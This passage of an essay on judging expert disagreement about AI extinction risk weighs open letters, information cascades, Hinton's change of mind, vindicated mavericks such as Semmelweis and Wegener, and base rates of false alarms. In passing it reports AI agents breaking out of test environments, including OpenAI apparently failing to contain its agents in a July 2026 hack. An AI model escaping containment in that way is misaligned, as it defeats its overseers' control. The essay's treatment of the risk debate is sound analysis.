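But however many such followers endorse X, the ratio can't rise above 9, which is what her opinion would be worth if the outsider knew she was excellent. Two fully independent experts of ordinary quality are enough to reach 16. As Barnett notes of a similar case, the follower's good opinion of the leader is what counts. Once an outsider knows that Y has checked X's competence and approved, hearing Y repeat X's latest view adds nothing.

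The proof holds for anyone who meets its condition, but outsiders can't assume that everyone who relies on another expert meets it, so they need to ask what the followers are good at judging. A machine-learning researcher who trusts Hinton's warnings because of his work on neural networks can judge that work well, but may not be able to judge how good Hinton is at foreseeing what superhuman machines would do.

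### Alarmed and unworried experts

Safety researchers often share funders, workplaces and reading, so the agreement of many worried researchers may be worth only as much as a few independent opinions. The three Anthropic researchers who went public on the same night, for example, were colleagues, and one of them was replying to another. If the writings that brought people into the field contain a mistake, many of their readers will probably repeat it. But those readers may also have tested the arguments and rejected some, and then their agreement with the rest is worth more than that of someone who accepted everything on trust.

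Unworried experts' opinions can be just as dependent on a shared background. People who learned the same methods from the same teachers, and who publish at the same conferences, may have the same blind spots. Most of Field's respondents, for example, were unfamiliar with the argument from instrumental convergence. Researchers who have never heard that argument can't be persuaded by it even if it is sound, so their lack of concern is almost no evidence against it. They may have other good reasons not to worry, such as long experience of how often AI systems fail at simple tasks. But if a hundred engineers draw the same conclusion from the same kind of experience, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be.

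A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Three fully independent experts with a ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 64. If the people on the other side merely reflect one such expert, their combined ratio is 4, however many of them there are. An outsider who began at even odds should then favour the three by 16 to 1. Goldman accepts that numbers may decide the question when almost every expert is on one side and each has some independence. Where the split is more even, he thinks outsiders will often know too little about the experts' reliability and independence to rely on the numbers. He adds that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

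People often point out that two of the three Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, are alarmed and only LeCun is not. If all three were fully independent and equally reliable, with a ratio of 4 each, Hinton and Bengio would together outweigh LeCun by 4 × 4 / 4 = 4. If Bengio were only partly independent of Hinton, as in the table, the ratio would be 6 / 4 = 1.5, which is very weak evidence. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a two-to-one majority means among people who have worked on the same ideas for decades.

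Agreement is worth most when it comes from people who tend to disagree. Barnett imagines two contrarians who are each right five times in six but disagree as often as those odds allow. Both are right two thirds of the time, and exactly one is right the rest of the time. They are never wrong together, so whenever they agree, they are right. Real experts' disagreements are less neat, but an outsider can still look for points on which opposing camps agree. LeCun thinks the alarm is baseless, but when he blames the July hack on leaky test environments, he accepts that OpenAI failed to contain its agents. His admission is better evidence of poor containment than one more statement from a worried safety researcher.

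### What a list of signatures is worth

Open letters are the most visible form of expert agreement about AI. In 2023, more than 300 AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition by AI company employees, is a more recent example.

People who sign a letter agree only to its text. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% or at 99% could sincerely sign the 2023 statement. It is therefore good evidence that hundreds of scientists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't support any particular estimate, least of all a very high one. A few people wrote the statement and the others decided whether they could accept it, so the signatories didn't each arrive at the wording separately.

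People also tend to see who has signed before they decide whether to sign. Coady thinks economists' work on information cascades captures what is right in Goldman's view. In a cascade, people sensibly ignore their own information because of what others have already done. Suppose each researcher starts from even odds, has a private hunch about the danger with a likelihood ratio of 4, and signs if the danger seems more likely than not. The first two have hunches that favour signing, so they sign. The third has a hunch against it, but the two signatures have a combined likelihood ratio of 16 and her hunch has a ratio of only 1/4. That leaves odds of 4 to 1 that the danger is real, so she signs too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so a thousand signatures would be worth no more as evidence than the first two.

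Researchers who have studied the question for years won't easily abandon their views, and many have surely signed open letters because of what they already believed rather than because others had signed. But an outsider can't tell how many, so a letter with a thousand names may be only slightly better evidence than one with a hundred. The same would be true of a letter declaring the danger a fantasy. A survey in which people answer without seeing one another's replies avoids this problem, but its results still depend on who chooses to reply.

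### Disagreement in an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a consensus behind their claim, and they address this in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website. They see widespread disagreement as a sign of a technically immature field. They think practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. The most honoured scientists in AI disagree on the equivalent question, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the field is at a stage like alchemy.

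Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without knowing how they worked. If two thirds of the most decorated scientists warned that the bombs might kill distant civilians, and the rest called that ridiculous, the disagreement would not reassure anyone.

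Expert disagreement about AI risk suggests an immature field, which is a good answer to people who treat the disagreement as a reason to relax. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, because experts in an immature field would probably disagree even if the danger weren't real. Suppose the chance of a split this deep is 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 10% estimate only to about 14%. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis.

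Yudkowsky and Soares could argue that ignorance sometimes justifies confidence. Someone who knows no medicine can still be almost sure that a random mixture of chemicals won't cure a disease, because nearly all mixtures are useless. If safe superhuman AI is just as rare among the systems companies might build, developers who don't understand their systems will almost certainly fail to build it. But this argument depends on how rare safe systems are, which experts dispute. If the field is too immature for LeCun to know that AI will be safe, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky and Soares can know that safe designs are so rare.

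If the field is immature, that is a reason for uncertainty, not for near-certainty of doom. Outsiders can't follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to evaluate the arguments themselves.

### When a change of mind is evidence

Some experts have held both views. In *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, the philosopher Elise Woodard (2025) asks why their change of mind should matter to anyone else, since it adds no new facts about the disputed question. She compares an opponent who has always disagreed with you to one who used to share your view. The convert knows your reasons from having held them and has rejected them anyway, so you can't easily attribute the disagreement to ignorance of your side.

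According to Woodard, another person's change of mind can give you grounds to doubt your own reasoning and re-examine the question, and it can hint at evidence you haven't seen. She doesn't think you have to adopt the new view, since the change shows only that the person may be better placed to judge than you are, and other information can outweigh it.

The change of mind must also be genuine, meaning that the person revised an earlier judgment. Someone who had only a vague impression and later formed an opinion doesn't count. Politicians sometimes report a conversion because they need votes, and sincere people misremember what they used to think. An apparent mass conversion may be what Woodard calls a preference cascade, in which people who already held an unpopular view start to voice it once the penalty for doing so falls.

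The surge of public alarm among AI company staff in 2026 could be a cascade of this kind. If Coxon is right that colleagues were already afraid in private, an outsider can't treat those who then spoke out as people who had changed their minds. But their opinions could also be more independent than they look, because people who held a view before it was safe to express can't have adopted it because everyone else was expressing it.

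A genuine change of mind is weak evidence if the person made it for reasons unrelated to truth, such as social pressure, comfort or gain. Woodard suggests looking at what the person gave up. Someone who adopts a view despite losing money or friends probably had strong reasons. But sacrifice is an unreliable guide because people who join cults also give up a great deal. A change is also stronger evidence when several people make it independently, when the convert knows the subject well, and when the convert has no history of erratic shifts or of abandoning true beliefs for false ones.

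When people change sides in only one direction, that can also be evidence, if they could change back. Someone once asked Arcesilaus, a Sceptic philosopher, why students of every other school went over to Epicurus but no Epicurean ever left. He answered that a man can become a eunuch but a eunuch can't become a man. Changing sides would embarrass an AI researcher who has publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and it would also embarrass LeCun, who has mocked the idea for years. So the fact that either hasn't changed sides is weaker evidence than it would be if doing so were easy.

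In his doctoral thesis, *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Dax Bennington (2020) argues that outsiders who rely on an expert should sometimes follow one who changes sides, even against the current consensus. The change must appear to rest on evidence, and the expert must appear free of cognitive bias. For example, Bennington thinks it is probably significant that Richard Muller, a physicist who had been sceptical of climate change, came to accept that it is real and that humans are the main cause.

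Bennington's harder example is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who thinks a piece of an alien craft may have reached the solar system. Loeb has risked his reputation for this view, which might mean he has good evidence. But the view has also brought him attention, and Bennington warns that a desire for fame could explain both the view and the willingness to suffer for it. Bennington isn't sure Loeb counts as a convert, since it is unclear what Loeb believed before. An outsider has more need to check Loeb's reasons than Muller's, because Loeb moved away from his field's consensus while Muller moved towards his.

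### Hinton's change of mind

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google and began to warn the public about AI. According to Fortune (2023), he had resigned specifically to share his concerns. He told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. According to MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave that week, he had long thought that computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain. He therefore had an earlier judgment to revise, as Woodard requires. It is less clear that he had ever carefully concluded that a more intelligent machine would be safe.

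Hinton gave reasons that an outsider can partly follow. The newest chatbots seemed to him to know far more than any one person, and he explained why in a BBC interview also covered by Fortune (2023). Many copies of a digital system can learn separately and share what they learn at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. The chatbots' abilities were new evidence, but Hinton had known for decades that one machine can copy another's data. The chatbots seem to have changed how he saw that fact. That is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, but it means that LeCun and others had access to all the same evidence and didn't draw the same conclusion.

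Hinton's motives are hard to fault, since he gave up a prominent job and said he regretted his life's work. But he was 75, as WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* noted, and had little career left to lose. His warnings brought him enormous attention, so Bennington's worry about fame applies to him too, although he was already among the most famous people in his field. He had also kept working on neural networks when hardly anyone thought they would succeed, so he doesn't readily adopt colleagues' opinions.

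It is harder to tell who influenced Hinton. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, few AI experts paid serious attention to the idea that machines would soon become extremely harmful before he spoke out. In U of T News' *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023), he named three researchers who were working on AI safety: Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, a graduate of his university, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who taught there. He knew people who took the danger seriously, but that doesn't show they persuaded him.

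Hinton warns that AI will surpass people and that such a system might seek control, and he probably reached these two claims by different routes. He reached the first by comparing digital systems with the brain, a subject he knew as well as anyone. His argument for the second rests on instrumental convergence, which safety researchers had described years earlier. If he took it from them, he was endorsing an existing argument after reading it critically, so an outsider shouldn't count him as a fully independent source for it. His change of mind is therefore better evidence that AI will surpass human intelligence than that it will turn against people.

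Hinton's change of mind has lasted, and Woodard gives more weight to changes that survive continued examination. Five months after Hinton left Google, CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023) reported that he hadn't backed down, and he was still giving the same warning in 2026. But he is repeating the opinion he formed in 2023, so an outsider who has already counted it shouldn't count each new interview as further evidence.

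LeCun didn't change his mind, and neither did Andrew Ng, another well-known AI scientist who rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity. Woodard notes that someone who seriously reconsiders a question and keeps the same answer deserves as much attention as someone who changes it. LeCun has had more than three years to consider Hinton's reasons, and he has watched AI improve enormously in that time. But keeping his view is evidence only if something could have changed it, so outsiders should check whether he has ever said what would worry him.

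Of the three prizewinners, Bengio has come closest to moving the other way, but he still fears the danger and has only become more hopeful about a remedy. To tell whether experts in general are becoming more alarmed, an outsider would need to know how many have moved in each direction. News reports are a poor guide to this, because they are more likely to cover a famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own work than a worried researcher who gradually calms down.

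Hinton's prominence also makes later agreement harder to interpret. Experts who were worried before May 2023 can't have taken their concern from his announcement. Some of those who became worried afterwards will have studied the arguments and could have rejected them. Others will have reasoned that if Hinton was afraid, they should be too. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but their agreement is then mainly evidence that Hinton is worth listening to, and an outsider who has already taken his view into account learns little more by counting them.

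## The argument from vindicated mavericks

Experts with few supporters can't appeal to agreement, so their defenders often appeal to history. Scientists have laughed at colleagues who turned out to be right, and the defenders suggest that the same thing is happening again. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some experts whom their colleagues ridiculed were right.
2. Colleagues ridicule or isolate this expert in the same way.
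3. So this expert is probably right, or at least deserves much more belief.

Galileo is the usual example. Marianne Doury, who studies argumentation, examined about thirty French television debates on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects. Defenders of these subjects often compared themselves to Galileo and their critics to the Inquisition, the Church court that tried him. The philosopher Finocchiaro writes in *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"* (2015) that creationists and climate sceptics also argue this way, but so do great scientists and philosophers.

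Doury found that people use the comparison with Galileo to argue either that everyone should accept the claim (the strong conclusion) or that nobody should dismiss it yet (the moderate one). The moderate conclusion rests on the fact that rejection by experts doesn't refute a claim, which is equally true of every rejected idea, including ideas that contradict one another. It can also mislead people who take "suspend judgment" to mean giving the claim a 50% chance of being true. If the chance was 1% before anyone mentioned Galileo, the comparison doesn't raise it to 50%.

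Finocchiaro thinks the proper way to criticise such an argument is to ask whether the two cases are alike. Popular versions of the famous cases are a poor basis for that comparison. The physicist James Trefil points out, for example, that it was the Church that persecuted Galileo, while scientists had been debating the Sun-centred system for a century. Most of Galileo's book on the subject defended that system with a mistaken theory of the tides.

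### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, Vienna's maternity hospital trained medical students in one clinic and midwives in another. From 1840 to 1846, the students' clinic had 98.4 maternal deaths per 1,000 births and the midwives' clinic had 36.2, according to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*. Most of the women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. The hospital admitted women to the clinics on alternate days, so differences between the patients couldn't explain the gap. Ignaz Semmelweis, a young doctor, realised that students were coming to the wards straight from dissecting corpses. In May 1847 he made everyone in the students' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate there was 12.7 per 1,000, slightly below the midwives' 13.3.

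Semmelweis's successor, Carl Braun, bitterly opposed his theory but probably kept the handwashing. In the popular story, Semmelweis's colleagues scorned it, dropped it once he had gone, and let women die. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus...*, checked this against the hospital's figures. From April 1849 to December 1853, only 66 more women died under Braun than Semmelweis's own death rate would predict, while a return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 extra deaths. The improvement didn't last. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, put the clinic's death rate at 9.1% in 1854 and describe the handwashing after Semmelweis left as half-hearted.

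Braun objected to Semmelweis's claim that childbed fever had only one cause, decaying animal matter. Doctors at the time thought that most diseases had many causes, and Braun listed 30 for this one, with infection from corpses at number 28. Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands carried the disease, but he didn't know that bacteria caused it. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had already argued in 1795 that it was contagious.

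Other doctors doubted that Semmelweis's handwashing had caused the fall in deaths. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, think this was the main objection. A Paris medical journal pointed to the "capricious and singular fluctuations" of epidemics. In the first three months of 1847, before the handwashing began, the recorded death rate had already been between 1% and 3.6%. An early report by one of Semmelweis's supporters hid this by comparing two unrepresentative averages, 18% before and 2.45% after.

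The doubt was reasonable in 1847, when only a few months of results existed. It was much less reasonable after 1848, because the students' clinic was unlikely to have matched the midwives' death rate for a whole year by chance. But doctors had no statistical test that could rule chance out, and Semmelweis didn't publish his own full account until 1860. Obstetricians took up antisepsis in the 1880s because of the discovery of bacteria and the success of Joseph Lister's methods in surgery. Lister had established those methods long before he heard of Semmelweis.

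### Wegener and continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He noted that the Atlantic's two coastlines fit together, that similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides, and that places that are now temperate contain traces of very different climates. He was right that continents move, but he attributed the movement to tides and the Earth's rotation, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys easily showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also calculated that Greenland was moving west by about 20 metres a year, hundreds of times faster than continents move. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes the head of the Danish survey, whose staff had measured the position twice, nine years apart, and found practically no change. He blamed the error on old observations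 made with primitive instruments.

Trefil thinks scientists were right to reject drift until better data arrived. They could explain the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, and they argued that Wegener had misidentified some of his rocks. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, think the rejection was irrational, and they support this with a calculation. They start by giving drift a 5% chance and then consider six pieces of evidence. Their figures amount to these likelihood ratios:

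| Evidence in the 1930s | Likelihood ratio for drift |
|---|---|
| Traces of ancient climates | 9 |
| Matching fossils | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 2.25 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.11 |
| American data on the Earth's crust | 0.44 |

These ratios multiply to 81, which raises the probability from 5% to 81%. But the result depends heavily on the three 9s, and Fano and Macchia chose them knowing that continents do move. A geologist who took land bridges seriously, or distrusted Wegener's evidence from rocks, would have chosen smaller numbers. If each 9 becomes a 3, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability is 14%. So competent people in the 1930s could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether drift was likely.

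In the 1960s, magnetic patterns on the ocean floor supplied the missing evidence, and Trefil says scientists changed their view in less than five years. They adopted plate tectonics, in which continents ride on larger moving plates, rather than Wegener's own theory. Wegener had also not been a lonely outsider, since he directed a major research institute and German scientists debated his book widely.

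### Marshall, Warren and stomach ulcers

Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress and thought that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Researchers in a large 1954 study had looked for them and found none. In 1979 Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, discovered that bacteria could live there, and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, began working with him in 1981. *Delayed Gratification*, in the Journal of Young Investigators, reports that Australia's gastroenterological society turned down Marshall's study in 1982. *The Lancet* published it in 1984.

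The study found that people infected with the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, had inflamed stomachs. Doctors doubted that the bacterium did any harm, which was reasonable at first because it might simply have thrived in stomachs that were already inflamed. Marshall then drank a culture of it. Doctors found that his stomach was inflamed, according to MDLinx's *Medical breakthroughs that were originally rejected*, although the headline of Weintraub's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (2010) says he got an ulcer. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium could cause inflammation, but it involved one person and didn't show that the bacterium caused ulcers.

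Trials in which antibiotics cured ulcers were much more convincing. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. They were wrong about far less than Semmelweis or Wegener were, although infection doesn't cause every ulcer, and common painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the others.

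### Neural networks before 2012

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are vindicated dissenters themselves. They worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early version in 1958, and newspapers reported that machines would soon walk and talk. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks couldn't perform some elementary tasks, and many researchers lost interest. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised a method for training networks with several layers, and in the 1990s LeCun's networks read handwritten numbers on bank cheques. But by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods.

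Researchers who doubted neural networks had good reasons to prefer rival methods, which were easier to train, better understood mathematically, and often as good or better on the small datasets available. They were right about what worked at the time, but that was a poor basis for deciding what networks could ever do. Hinton and his colleagues thought large networks would learn well, but they couldn't demonstrate it without more data and faster computers.

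In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per picture. Their network missed the right answer about 15% of the time, and the runner-up missed it about 26%. Within a few years, most researchers in the field had switched to neural networks.

The pioneers hadn't been right about everything. In the 2000s Hinton and Bengio had promoted a technique that prepared a network one layer at a time before the main training. The winning network didn't use it, and instead combined the training method from the 1980s with more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. The pioneers' isolation is also easy to exaggerate, since they had university posts, students and some funding throughout.

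### How little ridicule proves

Colleagues of all these dissenters could have learned something from the death rates, the rocks, the biopsies or the cheque readers, but very little from other people's laughter. Carl Sagan made this point in 1979. After listing great innovators whom people had laughed at, he added, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown" (reprinted in Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks*, 2012).

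Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 experts dissent from their fields and 10 of them are right. Colleagues ridicule 9 of those 10 and 800 of the 990 who are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridiculed | 9 | 800 | 809 |
| Not ridiculed | 1 | 190 | 191 |
| All dissenters | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Before learning how colleagues reacted, an outsider should give a dissenter a 1.0% chance of being right. Learning that colleagues ridiculed the dissenter raises that chance only to 9 in 809, or 1.1%. The increase is small because colleagues ridicule 81% of wrong dissenters and 90% of right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The argument confuses the 90% chance that a right dissenter is ridiculed with the 1.1% chance that a ridiculed dissenter is right.

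Real dissenters may prove right well over 1% of the time. But even if half of them were right, the same ratio would raise a ridiculed dissenter's chance of being right only from 50% to about 53%. Ridicule alone could turn a 1% chance into an even one only if colleagues ridiculed right dissenters at 99 times the rate of wrong ones. In the example, they could ridicule only 9 of the 990 who are wrong.

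The argument seems stronger than this because people remember the dissenters who were right. If popular histories covered all 9 ridiculed dissenters who were right but only 3 of the 800 who were wrong, a reader would see 9 out of 12, or 75%, vindicated. Doury notes that critics can answer Galileo's case with stories of failed theories, but that none of those stories is nearly as famous.

Jacques Benveniste, one of the forgotten 800, was a French immunologist who reported in *Nature* in 1988 that an antibody solution still affected blood cells after so many dilutions that no antibody could remain. The journal sent investigators to his laboratory, and the effect disappeared when the investigators hid from the researchers which samples were which. Benveniste never accepted defeat and, in Finocchiaro's account, increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo.

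The winners' stories also change as people retell them. The James Lind Library dates the revival of Semmelweis's reputation to 1887, when a Hungarian doctor's paper started to turn a nearly forgotten man into a martyr. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) explains that geologists made Wegener their founding hero in the 1960s, although others had proposed versions of drift since 1596. Writers who leave out the hero's mistakes and the critics' better reasons make the past look like a contest between genius and stupidity. A modern dissenter can then seem to resemble Semmelweis when they mostly resemble the legend about him.

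### The same argument for alarm and for reassurance

People who warned early about AI can claim to be vindicated mavericks. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Yudkowsky has been warning of disaster since the early 2000s. For years most AI researchers ignored the subject, and in 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Now two of the field's most honoured scientists share the early warners' worry.

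The people who warned early about AI have been vindicated in part. They said that AI could become very powerful and that its dangers deserved serious study, and many researchers who once disagreed now accept both claims. But this change of opinion doesn't settle the question the way evidence from the ocean floor settled the question of continental drift. No comparable evidence has shown that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The early warners' success is a good reason to hear their arguments, but it only weakly supports Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

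Other people cite the pioneers' success with neural networks as a reason to believe their present warnings. Hinton was right when most of his field thought he was wasting his time, so perhaps he is right again. This argument is better than one from ridicule alone, because Hinton did judge a hard question correctly. But LeCun judged the same question correctly, also against the majority, and he draws the opposite conclusion about the danger. An outsider who gives Hinton extra credit for being right about neural networks has to give LeCun about as much.

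All three men were right about neural networks. This shows good judgment about what such systems could learn, so their opinions about what future systems will be able to do deserve some weight. Their record is much weaker evidence of good judgment about catastrophe, because catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave, and nobody can practise predicting it.

Jeffreys's case shows how little being right once can tell us about a scientist's later judgments, even on the same subject. He was right that Wegener's forces couldn't move continents. According to Corneliussen in *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, he then rejected plate tectonics too, and kept rejecting it as the evidence mounted. A scientist who ignores the majority and turns out to be right may simply be stubborn, and would then hold on to a mistake just as firmly.

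Critics of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also have admirers who see them as lone realists amid hype. LeCun has said for years that these models won't lead to human-level intelligence, even as most of the industry invested heavily in them. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was hitting a wall, and prominent people in the industry mocked him. But the industry's mockery is no better evidence that these critics are right than the field's neglect was that Yudkowsky was right. A critic could also be right about language models and wrong about danger, since some other kind of AI might be dangerous.

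Almost any expert on AI risk can claim to be isolated if they choose the right community to compare themselves with, so the argument's second premise can be true of two experts who contradict each other.

### When resistance is suspicious

The best defence of the argument is that expert communities have resisted sound ideas for bad reasons. Oreskes (1999) argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* that American geologists opposed the theory because it seemed to conflict with their standards of practice, not because Wegener lacked a mechanism. In 1922 one of them, H. F. Reid, complained that Wegener had guessed at a cause and then deduced the facts from it, when science should reason from facts to causes. Doctors had a strong motive to reject Semmelweis's theory, because it implied that they had been killing their own patients.

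When experts reject a claim for bad reasons, their rejection is weaker evidence against it, but that doesn't make the claim likely. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone knows what the experts think, and that experts who examine claims fairly are ten times as likely to reject a false one as a true one. If they reject this claim after a fair examination, its chance of being true falls to about 1%. If an outsider then learns that they would have rejected it whether or not it was true, the rejection is no longer evidence either way, and the chance returns to 10%. Only evidence for the claim itself can raise it further.

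An outsider can look for several signs that a community is resisting a claim for bad reasons. One is that critics attack the dissenter's background, manners or style of reasoning without answering the evidence. Another is that they obstruct a fair test. In Vienna, a colleague proposed a commission to evaluate Semmelweis's results, but Semmelweis's superior protested and a government ministry stopped it, as Lynøe and colleagues recount. Semmelweis later asked for hospital data and didn't get it. A third sign is that critics adopt a dissenter's practice while denouncing the theory behind it, as Braun apparently did with handwashing.

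A claim also deserves more attention if the experts who know the relevant evidence best accept it. According to Inside Science, Wegener's supporters were mostly southern geologists, especially in South Africa, while northern geologists opposed him. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so continental drift solved problems they weren't working on.

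Signs like these could be much more informative than ridicule. In the invented example, suppose critics obstructed a fair test for 6 of the 9 ridiculed dissenters who were right, but for only 80 of the 800 who were wrong. Obstruction would be nearly 7 times as common among those who were right, but a dissenter who met with both ridicule and obstruction would still have only a 6 in 86 chance, or about 7%, of being right. Benveniste didn't meet with obstruction. *Nature* published his results and then tested them, so its rejection of them counts heavily against him.

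Some resistance to warnings about AI looks suspicious, because Field's survey suggests that many people who dismiss Hinton's warning have never examined the instrumental convergence argument behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't defend their claim of near-certain doom by saying that critics haven't examined the arguments, because safety researchers know those arguments well and some still give much lower odds. Irving, for example, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%.

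LeCun can't easily claim that a closed community has shut him out either. Researchers who fear AI have answered his arguments in public for years, and he runs a company that can test his view of language models by building something better. If the company succeeds, he will have twice been right against the majority about which methods work, but that won't show that its system is safe.

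## How often dissenting warnings and dismissals have proved right

Ridicule barely changes a dissenter's chance of being right, so an outsider needs an initial estimate of that chance. A natural starting point is a base rate, the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. Nobody has worked one out for dissenting experts. Doing so would require listing every dissenting claim in a field before anyone knew the outcomes, then waiting a long time to see which were right. Most of the partial counts that exist cover warnings about health and the environment, and they mix dissenters' warnings with ones that most experts or officials supported.

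### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes on dangers that governments recognised too late. Critics of early regulation object that it produces many false alarms, so in the second volume (2013) Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went looking for them. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They concluded that only four really were:

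- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as the year before.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the US required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- US regulators were slow to allow companies to irradiate food to kill germs, although reviews found that such food was safe to eat.

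Four of the 88 accusations of false alarm met Hansen and Tickner's definition. An outsider can't use this figure to work out what share of warnings are true, because nobody counted the total number of warnings.

The definition of a false alarm is also strict. A regulator must have acted on the warning, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the danger wasn't real. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't qualify, even though large studies found no link, because no regulator acted on it. Hansen and Tickner classed about a third of the 88 cases as real dangers and another third as undecided. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria in an earlier version of the count label some highly uncertain risks as real, which could explain why that version found so few false alarms.

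Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their evidence doesn't support this, because the 14 case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume covered dangers that governments had been slow to act on, rather than a random sample of all warnings.

Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, reached nearly the opposite result. He searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms that resembled the one over climate change, and collected 71 suggestions. He kept the 26 that predicted human catastrophe from environmental damage, had the backing of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. He judged that none of these forecasts was accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of the cases well and disputed how Green and his co-worker Scott Armstrong had scored both. One was the warning about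 radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, pointed out that they had scored this warning as wrong in direction, as if radon saved lives, although most experts think it causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States.

In the 1970s Edward Lawless described public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. About 30 years later, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 of the health warnings among them and found that 18 were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were neither more nor less likely to be true. This sample is fairer than the other two because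 Lawless chose the cases before their outcomes were clear, but he chose them for being controversial, and most warnings never reach the newspapers.

The best-designed count covers a much more modest kind of warning, first reports of suspected drug side effects. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) took every such report he could find in four leading medical journals from 1963 and checked 18 years later whether it had proved right. Of the 52 reports, 33 already had convincing evidence, for example because the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed checking, and later research confirmed only 7. So at least 40 of the 52 warnings (77%) were right, but the figure was 37% for those that started with weak evidence. The 12 unconfirmed reports may include some true ones, since a very rare reaction might not recur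 for years.

One of the seven was a report that contraceptive pills could cause heart attacks. A study confirmed this after seven years, and doctors in general accepted it after 13.

Doctors who report a side effect aren't usually defying their colleagues, so Venning's percentages don't carry over to dissenters. His division by quality of evidence is more useful. Someone who warns that AI agents can break out of a test environment can point to a case where they did, and others can try to reproduce it. There is no comparable evidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone, or that it would be harmless.

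Many warnings are never confirmed or refuted. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) followed up 56 suspected side effects that researchers had found in databases of patients' reports, and no later study had confirmed any of them. Of the 63 case reports in their earlier review, 52 had never been properly evaluated, and controlled studies supported 3. The success rate in that review is therefore about 5% (3 in 63) if the unevaluated reports count as false, and about 27% (3 in 11) if they are excluded.

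### Famine, scarcity and the end of the world

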